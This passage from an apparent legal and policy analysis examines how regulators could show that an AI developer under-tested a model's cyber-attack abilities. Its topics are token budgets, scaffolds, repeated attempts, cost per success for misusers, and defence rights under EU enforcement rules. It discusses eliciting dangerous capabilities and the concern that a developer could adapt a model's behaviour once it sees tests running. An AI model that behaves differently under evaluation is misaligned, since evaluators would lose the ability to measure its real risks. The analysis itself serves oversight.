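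The misuser must also be able to fail without consequences. Marchand and colleagues counted a crash as a failure because, on a real system, it would attract attention and end the attempt. Twenty attempts may therefore be realistic if the target is careless and the model's weights are public, but quite unrealistic if the target is monitored or the model's developer closes suspicious accounts.

Splitting a testing budget across several short attempts helps on some tasks but can hurt on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved at least once from 41.7% to 60.6%. On TerminalBench the share rose only from 65.7% to 72.0%, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. A developer that made many short attempts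 at long cyber tasks could therefore still have missed abilities that appear only in longer attempts.

### Dividing the gap in the example

To find the source of the 17 extra tasks, the evaluator can start from the developer's settings and change one at a time. Suppose it gets these results, which use a new set of invented figures.

| Test | Tasks solved, of 50 | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's original test | 10 | |
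| Matched run at the same settings | 12 | 2 |
| Unguarded version | 14 | 2 |
| Newer scaffold | 17 | 3 |
| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | 22 | 5 |
| Five attempts instead of one | 27 | 5 |

The 2 tasks added by the matched run are well within the margin of error. The developer could have tested the unguarded version all along, but doing so would have raised the total only to 14 tasks. The developer's policy requires more protection at 40%, or 20 tasks, and the model reaches that threshold when the evaluator raises the token budget. On these figures, the dispute is mostly about whether the developer should have tested with a larger token budget.

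Making the changes in a different order would divide the gap differently, however, because the larger budget adds more with the newer scaffold. If the evaluator had raised the token budget first and the model had then solved 16 tasks, the budget would have added 2 tasks instead of 5, and the scaffold 6 instead of 3. The scaffold would then have pushed the model over the threshold.

The legal question is what the developer would have found if it had done everything it should have done with what it had. Averaging over all possible orders would divide the credit evenly, but it would not answer that question. If the newer scaffold did not exist at release, the most informative run combines the unguarded version and 50 million tokens with the developer's own scaffold, and the table does not contain that run.

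The evaluator could test every combination fairly cheaply. Two versions of the model and two scaffolds make four conditions. Five attempts at each of the 50 tasks in each condition, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would take 1,000 runs, or about $10,000 at AISI's average cost. The transcripts also show which tasks the model had solved by 2.5 million tokens and which it solved on the first attempt, so the smaller tests need no separate runs. Inferring the results for the smaller token budget this way works only if the model has no information about its budget, since it might otherwise use its tokens differently.

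### Whether the method was known

A fine requires intent or negligence, so it matters what the developer knew or should have known about larger token budgets when it ran its test. Raising a token cap required no new technique, but AISI dates the point at which it became worthwhile to the models of November 2025. AISI published its findings on cyber tasks in March 2026 and the wider study in June. Compaction is a standard feature of Inspect, AISI's free toolkit.

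The hard cases are tests run between November 2025 and March 2026, when the models had changed but AISI had not yet reported the change. Outsiders could not have known much about it, but a developer is often the first to learn how its model behaves in long attempts, for example from its engineers' daily use. The Commission would need internal messages or logs to show that the developer knew.

Developers could also point to the government's own practice. AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task when it measured its earlier trend in cyber abilities, and Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, used the same cap in the first version of their study in early 2026. A regulator would find it awkward to call a developer careless for using that cap in the same months. But AISI was measuring a trend, and it said at the time that the cap could understate what models can do. A developer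 deciding whether a model is safe to release has more reason to find out the most it can do.

Both the Commission and developers will find it hard to establish common practice. McFadyen and colleagues collected published descriptions of how developers and others had run these tests. Of the 61 sources, 42 did not state a token limit, and more than half did not state the number of attempts per task. The Commission can ask developers for these settings, but a developer that wants to show its competitors did no better has little published evidence to cite.

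### What more testing would have cost

Repeating the 40 failed tasks once with 50 million tokens would have cost about $400 at AISI's average cost per run, and no more than $2,400 at its maximum of $60. Either sum is trivial for a company that trains advanced models. Time is a better excuse, since runs with larger budgets take longer and engineers have to read the transcripts and repair broken tools. A developer with many dangerous abilities to test could not run every test at the highest budget, but it could have tried a larger budget on a few tasks from each area and extended testing where results improved.

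The cost to a misuser matters because the Code of Practice ties the developer's effort to what relevant misusers could do. A result that only a rich state could afford may fall outside a scenario about criminal gangs. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. Cost per success is high at very low budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly into attempts that have already gone wrong.

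A misuser with little money would probably stop near the lowest point of that curve. A developer that had tested up to that point would have a good answer to an accusation that it had tested too little against such people, but not against a well-funded group, which would care more about succeeding than about the price. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both ends of the effort curve.

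Prices also fall after release. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls by a factor of 73 a year at the median, or 27 by another calculation that leaves out an outlier. At the lower rate, something that costs $9,000 at release would cost $1,000 eight months later. Much of the fall comes from newer and cheaper models, so the price of running the developer's own model may fall more slowly. Still, a developer that excluded an attack only because it was slightly too expensive at release had little reason to expect it to stay too expensive.

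### Whether the score was still rising

The best evidence of whether the developer stopped testing too early may be its own logs, which record when the model solved each task. Suppose the model had solved 7 tasks by 1.25 million tokens and 10 by 2.5 million. The last doubling of the budget then added 3 tasks, or 6 percentage points. If every further doubling added as much, as AISI's cyber results suggest, the score would reach about 46% at 50 million tokens, above the threshold.

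Three tasks were enough to show that the developer should run a longer test, although they were too few for a reliable forecast and the curve could have flattened soon afterwards. If the model had solved its tenth task at 600,000 tokens and nothing after that, the predicted gain from the same calculation would have been zero, and stopping would have looked reasonable.

A curve that ends flat is still weaker evidence than one that ends rising. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at one budget does not rule out success at a larger one, because the smooth average hides individual tasks that a model suddenly solves at higher budgets. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as its budget grows. Until testers agree on such a rule, a developer can protect itself by rerunning a sample of failed tasks at several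 times its normal budget cap and keeping the results. If that sample showed no improvement, a regulator could hardly call the developer careless.

### The developer's own policy and margin

A developer's safety policy can show how much testing the developer thought necessary before anyone accused it of doing too little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed twelve of these policies in December 2025. OpenAI scored 90% for describing how thoroughly it would elicit a model's abilities, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. Seven companies scored 10% or less for explaining how they would account for later improvements such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds. Some companies have since rewritten their policies.

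If the developer in the example had promised to match the resources of well-funded attackers and then stopped at 2.5 million tokens, it would have fallen short of its own standard. Such a promise can matter in California too, although according to the review, it is unclear what counts as violating a policy. A developer whose policy doesn't cover elicitation has broken no promise, but EU law still applies to it.

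The policy should also leave a margin for what the test missed. The developer's 20% was 20 points below its threshold, but if each doubling of the token budget adds 6 points, that margin is used up after a little over three doublings, at about 25 million tokens. The developer could have calculated before release that the margin protected only against attackers who use less than ten times as many tokens per attempt as it did.

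A margin also has to allow for attacks becoming cheaper. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside their own models, such as the falling cost of elicitation. Meta was one of the exceptions, because its policy acknowledged that "financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse".

### Two versions of the facts

The same scores can come from a negligent developer or a careful one. In both versions below, the developer reports a score of 10 tasks and the evaluator later gets 27.

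Suppose first that the developer runs its test in September 2026, when AISI's results on cyber tasks have been public for six months. The developer's logs show that the model solves 10 tasks, 3 of them in the last half of the token budget, and that 31 of its 40 failed attempts end when the budget runs out. An engineer asks to repeat those 31 with 50 million tokens, which would cost about $310 and take four days. A manager refuses because the release is a week away. The company has promised in its policy to test with the resources of organised criminals. When the evaluator later runs the unguarded version with the developer's own scaffold and 50 million tokens, it solves 21 tasks on average.

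This is a strong case for negligence, and most of it would stand without the re-test. The larger budget was known, cheap and within reach of the attackers the company had promised to consider, and the logs showed that it was likely to help. The evaluator's result of 21 answers one defence, that the longer runs would have found nothing. The newer scaffold hardly matters, because the developer could have reached the threshold without it. If the manager refused the longer runs because they might block the release, the Commission might even argue that the breach was intentional.

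Now suppose the developer runs its test in September 2025. The model solves no more tasks after 900,000 tokens, and in most of the failed attempts it loses track of its work and repeats the same commands. The developer reruns ten of the failed tasks with 10 million tokens, and the model solves none. The developer records this and sets its threshold 20 points above the score, because re-tests of its earlier models had found increases of at most 12 points. The newer scaffold comes out in February 2026, and the evaluator uses it in May. With the developer's old scaffold and 50 million tokens, the unguarded version solves only 16 tasks, or 32%.

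The developer can convincingly defend its token budget. It checked whether more tokens would help and found that they would not. Even with the full 50 million, the model would not have reached the threshold using the tools available at the time. An official who knew only the 27 would probably think the result was more predictable than it was.

The developer would still have to explain why it tested only the version with safeguards and tried most tasks only once. Both are faults under the Code, and the Commission could use the records to pursue them, but these faults would not establish that the developer should have foreseen a score of 54%. By the re-test in May 2026, AISI's findings had been public for two months and the newer scaffold for three. The Commission might therefore have a better case that the developer was slow to re-test the model than that it had tested it carelessly before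 release.

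## Whether the developer can check and repeat the re-test

A developer that disputes the evaluator's 54% figure would want to read the transcripts, look for broken tools and leftover answers, and rerun the test. In the EU, the developer can read some of the evaluator's records once the Commission has set out its case, and outside experts can read more on the developer's behalf. No rule expressly entitles the developer to a repeat of the test.

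### The right to answer

Article 7 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 gives the developer at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, and for a waiver of the page limit. The final text has no such waiver, but the developer can request an extension before the deadline if it gives reasons. Annexes do not count towards the 50 pages if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in length, so the developer can attach results from its own tests.

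The regulation mentions only written replies. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had objected that competition cases normally offer an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm CMS, calls the defence rights "tightly structured".

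Three weeks may be enough for a developer to repeat a test, but only if it knows exactly what to repeat. The re-test in the example used up to 12.5 billion tokens, or about 413,000 a minute over 21 days, which a company that serves a popular model can manage.

Articles 7 and 8 apply only to proceedings that may end in a fine. If the Commission used the 54% to request a withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act, the developer would have to rely on Article 94, even though a withdrawal could cost it more than a fine. Article 94 gives the developer the more general procedural rights of EU product law.

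### What the developer and its experts can see

The developer cannot see the file until it receives the preliminary findings. Under Article 8, it then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the whole file unredacted, possibly only on the Commission's premises. They must not work for the developer or tell its staff what they read. The Commission can withhold documents even from them in exceptional circumstances, or provide redacted versions to avoid disproportionate delay.

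Some of this secrecy protects competitors. The Commission might cite other companies' confidential reports on their elicitation to show that the developer fell behind the state of the art, and the developer's staff should not see those reports. Hiding transcripts of the developer's own model from the engineers who know it best is harder to justify, because an outside expert might overlook an odd error message that an engineer would recognise as a fault in the connection.

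The experts can ask the Commission to release a non-confidential version of a document to the developer. They must ask within one week of first access, and the Commission agrees only in exceptional cases. The re-test produced 250 transcripts of up to 50 million tokens each, so the experts would have to choose which ones to request long before they had read them all.

It is also unclear whether the accessible file includes transcripts and test code. Article 8(5) excludes "internal documents" of the Commission, the scientific panel and several other bodies, and the Commission could argue that its own staff's trial runs are internal. The list does not include independent experts, so their transcripts seem to be accessible, but the Commission might claim the exclusion for an expert it had appointed from the panel. The Commission could also argue that code is not covered, because Article 8 grants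 access to documents and Article 7 lists "source code" separately from "documents". That would be a weak reason to withhold the scaffold, because file access is meant to let the developer answer the case against it.

The same paragraph lets the Commission disclose excluded material that it needs to prove an infringement, but does not require it to disclose excluded material that would help the developer, such as a trial run in which the newer scaffold solved only 12 tasks.

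The industry responses to the draft do not settle these questions. CCIA Europe mainly feared that too many people would see companies' source code and trade secrets, so it asked for tighter limits on access. Those limits could make it harder for an accused developer to examine the evidence.

### Testing without the developer's logs

Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The developer may then have no record of which version the evaluator used, how many attempts it made or whether it reported only the best run. The regulation does not expressly require the Commission or its experts to keep logs of their own.

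Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports the power to disable a developer's logging during tests, because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. BSA argues that Article 92 of the AI Act gives no basis for this power, and that without logs a developer cannot verify that the evaluator used its access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe adds that disabling logs conflicts with the developer's duty under Article 55 to protect its model against attack. BSA proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol, and CCIA Europe proposed controlled evaluation environments that keep the logs running. The final text dropped the draft's reference to "removing" logging measures but kept the power to disable them.

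Uuk's argument is strong while the test is running but much weaker afterwards. The developer's servers could encrypt the log with a key that only a third party holds, and the third party could release the key to the developer's experts if the Commission opened proceedings. Because Article 2(3) covers only what is necessary, a developer could argue that encrypting the log makes a complete shutdown of logging unnecessary. The Commission could object that even an encrypted log reveals when the evaluator is active and how much it uses the model.

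### The right to a second opinion on food samples

The closest precedent is *Steffensen* (2003), a case about sausages in the Court of Justice of the European Communities. German inspectors took jars of the manufacturer Plumrose's sausages from shops on six dates between 1997 and 1999. Each time, they left a second sample at the shop so that the manufacturer could have it analysed. None of these samples reached Plumrose, and shops usually kept them for only a month. Laboratories found that the sausages contained previously prepared sausage and so fell short of the quality implied by their "country-style" name. The local authority fined Joachim Steffensen, the employee responsible for supervising the products, 500 German marks.

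An EU directive required member states to ensure that "those subject to inspection may apply for a second opinion". The court held that a manufacturer could rely on this right directly. The authorities could not depend on contracts between manufacturers and shops to ensure that the manufacturer heard about the samples, because the right was useless without that information.

The court left the German court to decide whether to exclude laboratory results that the manufacturer had been unable to check. The German court had to consider whether the evidence belonged to a technical field unfamiliar to judges, whether it was likely to dominate the outcome, and whether Steffensen still had "a real opportunity to comment effectively" on it. It had to exclude the results if using them would make the hearing unfair. Because that decision was the German court's, the judgment does not show whether the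 fine stood.

The AI Act has no clause on second opinions, so a developer cannot claim the right that Plumrose had. But the fair-hearing part of the judgment does not depend on food law. The Commission had argued that the right to a fair hearing did not apply, because the fine was an administrative act. The court disagreed, since the question was whether a court could use the results as evidence. A developer that challenged a fine in the EU courts could make the same argument about the results of a re-test.

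The judgment relies on *Mantovanelli v. France*, a 1997 case in which the European Court of Human Rights was not convinced that the applicants had been able to comment effectively on a technical expert's report. The court also held that parties have no general right to attend an expert's interviews or see every document the expert considered. In *Hamzagić v. Croatia* (2021), the European Court found no violation when a Croatian court relied on reports from an authority's own experts without the further specialist examination that the applicant had requested. That was a civil case, and a developer facing a large fine could argue for stronger protection, but it would be unwise to count on a neutral party repeating the re-test.

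### What a second sample of a model would be

Inspectors who take a jar of a product for testing leave a second one with the manufacturer because the laboratory uses up the first. Testing does not use up an AI model, and its weights can be copied exactly. The developer usually still has the weights but not the other materials needed to repeat the test, so an equivalent of the second jar would have to combine the developer's weights with the regulator's test materials.

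| Part of the second sample | Who normally holds it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the tested version | Developer, or the evaluator if it fine-tuned the model | The holder deletes them |
| Tasks and practice networks | Both in the example, only the evaluator if they are secret | The evaluator refuses to release them |
| Scaffold, tools and prompts | Evaluator | Another company owns the software |
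| Grader | Evaluator | A grading model that runs as an online service changes |
| Settings and transcripts | Evaluator | The evaluator has the only copy |

The jars lasted about a month in the shops, but preliminary findings about a model could arrive years after the re-test, when some of the software may no longer run. The evaluator could avoid this by archiving the complete test environment on the day it finishes and giving the developer a hash of the archive, so the developer could detect any later change.

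A repeat would not give exactly 27. With the same tasks and settings, chance alone would give the total a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 tasks. A repeat that solved 24 would support the evaluator's result, and one that solved 14 would cast serious doubt on it. Neither result would show whether the settings were a fair standard for judging the developer. The developer's experts would need the transcripts to find out whether the model had copied answers from leftover files, because a repeat could reproduce the same fault.

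### How courts judge scientific evidence

Before a US federal court admits an expert's opinion, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party presenting the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, which replaced an older "general acceptance" test, lets judges consider a method's known or potential error rate, among other factors. According to Rumberger's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, the latest amendment clarified this standard without changing it. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* traces the amendment partly to forensic experts who claimed more certainty than their methods supported.

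An expert on the re-test could probably testify that the model solved 27 of 50 tasks under recorded settings, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. To testify that a competent developer would have found the same result, the expert would need a different error rate, which is how often a re-test finds such a gap even after careful testing by the developer. No published study seems to have measured that rate, so a judge might admit the score but exclude the conclusion about the developer.

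US agencies generally do not have to apply Rule 702 in their own hearings. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they may admit almost any relevant evidence in a formal hearing, but they need "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" to impose a sanction. If the Federal Trade Commission sued a developer in federal court instead, Rule 702 would apply. California's courts, which would probably hear a case under the state's transparency act, have their own rules on expert evidence.

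The EU courts also examine the science behind the Commission's decisions. Chambers' *Titanium dioxide General Court strikes down classification as human carcinogen* describes a case in which the Commission had classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen, largely because of one study. The EU's expert committee had not properly accounted for the particles' density when it interpreted the study. The General Court called this a manifest error and annulled the classification, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment. A developer could cite this case if the Commission had relied on a re-test without noticing, for instance, that 8 of the 27 solutions came from leftover files.

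### Repeating a secret test

The best reason for keeping a test secret is to stop the developer from training later models on the tasks. Article 8(10) limits the use of documents from the file to the proceedings and related cases, so training on them would break the rules, but the Commission would struggle to detect it. Dangerous content is a weaker reason for withholding the test from the developer, which already has the model that wrote the attack, but it does justify strict security for outside lawyers and experts. In the example, the developer already has the 50 tasks, so these reasons would mostly justify withholding the scaffold.

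If the tasks are secret, a neutral laboratory could repeat the test without showing them to the developer. The developer would supply the weights, and the evaluator would supply everything else. The laboratory would report the result for each task, any faults it found and how the score changed at the developer's original settings. The developer's outside experts could then question the laboratory about individual transcripts.

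Finding such a laboratory would be difficult. Uuk thinks there are so few qualified evaluators that he would let people join directly from AI companies until August 2028. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The developer would have reason to doubt the laboratory's neutrality if the Commission alone chose and paid it, so both sides should agree on the laboratory, ideally before the first test.

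A sealed task set would prevent a different problem, in which the evaluator happens to choose tasks the model is good at. The evaluator could prepare 100 tasks, use 50 chosen at random and deposit the other 50, sealed, with the laboratory. A repeat on the sealed tasks would be less precise because the tasks would differ. With both scores near 54%, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 10 points. So a second score of 42% would be compatible with a first score of 54%, but it would leave real doubt about whether the model was above the 40% threshold.

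The EU courts could also order a neutral repeat of the re-test. Sobotta (2019), in *EUFJE Questionnaire 2019*, notes that the Court of Justice's statute lets it ask any person or organisation for an expert opinion. But they could do so only after the Commission had imposed the fine, possibly years after the re-test.

If the Commission refuses to let the re-test be repeated in any form, the strength of the developer's objection depends on how heavily the case relies on the score. The developer can answer an accusation based on its own logs, such as the single attempts or a manager's refusal to pay for longer runs, without seeing the evaluator's tasks. But if the 54% is the main evidence and neither the developer nor its experts can examine how the evaluator got it, *Steffensen* gives the developer a strong argument for excluding it.
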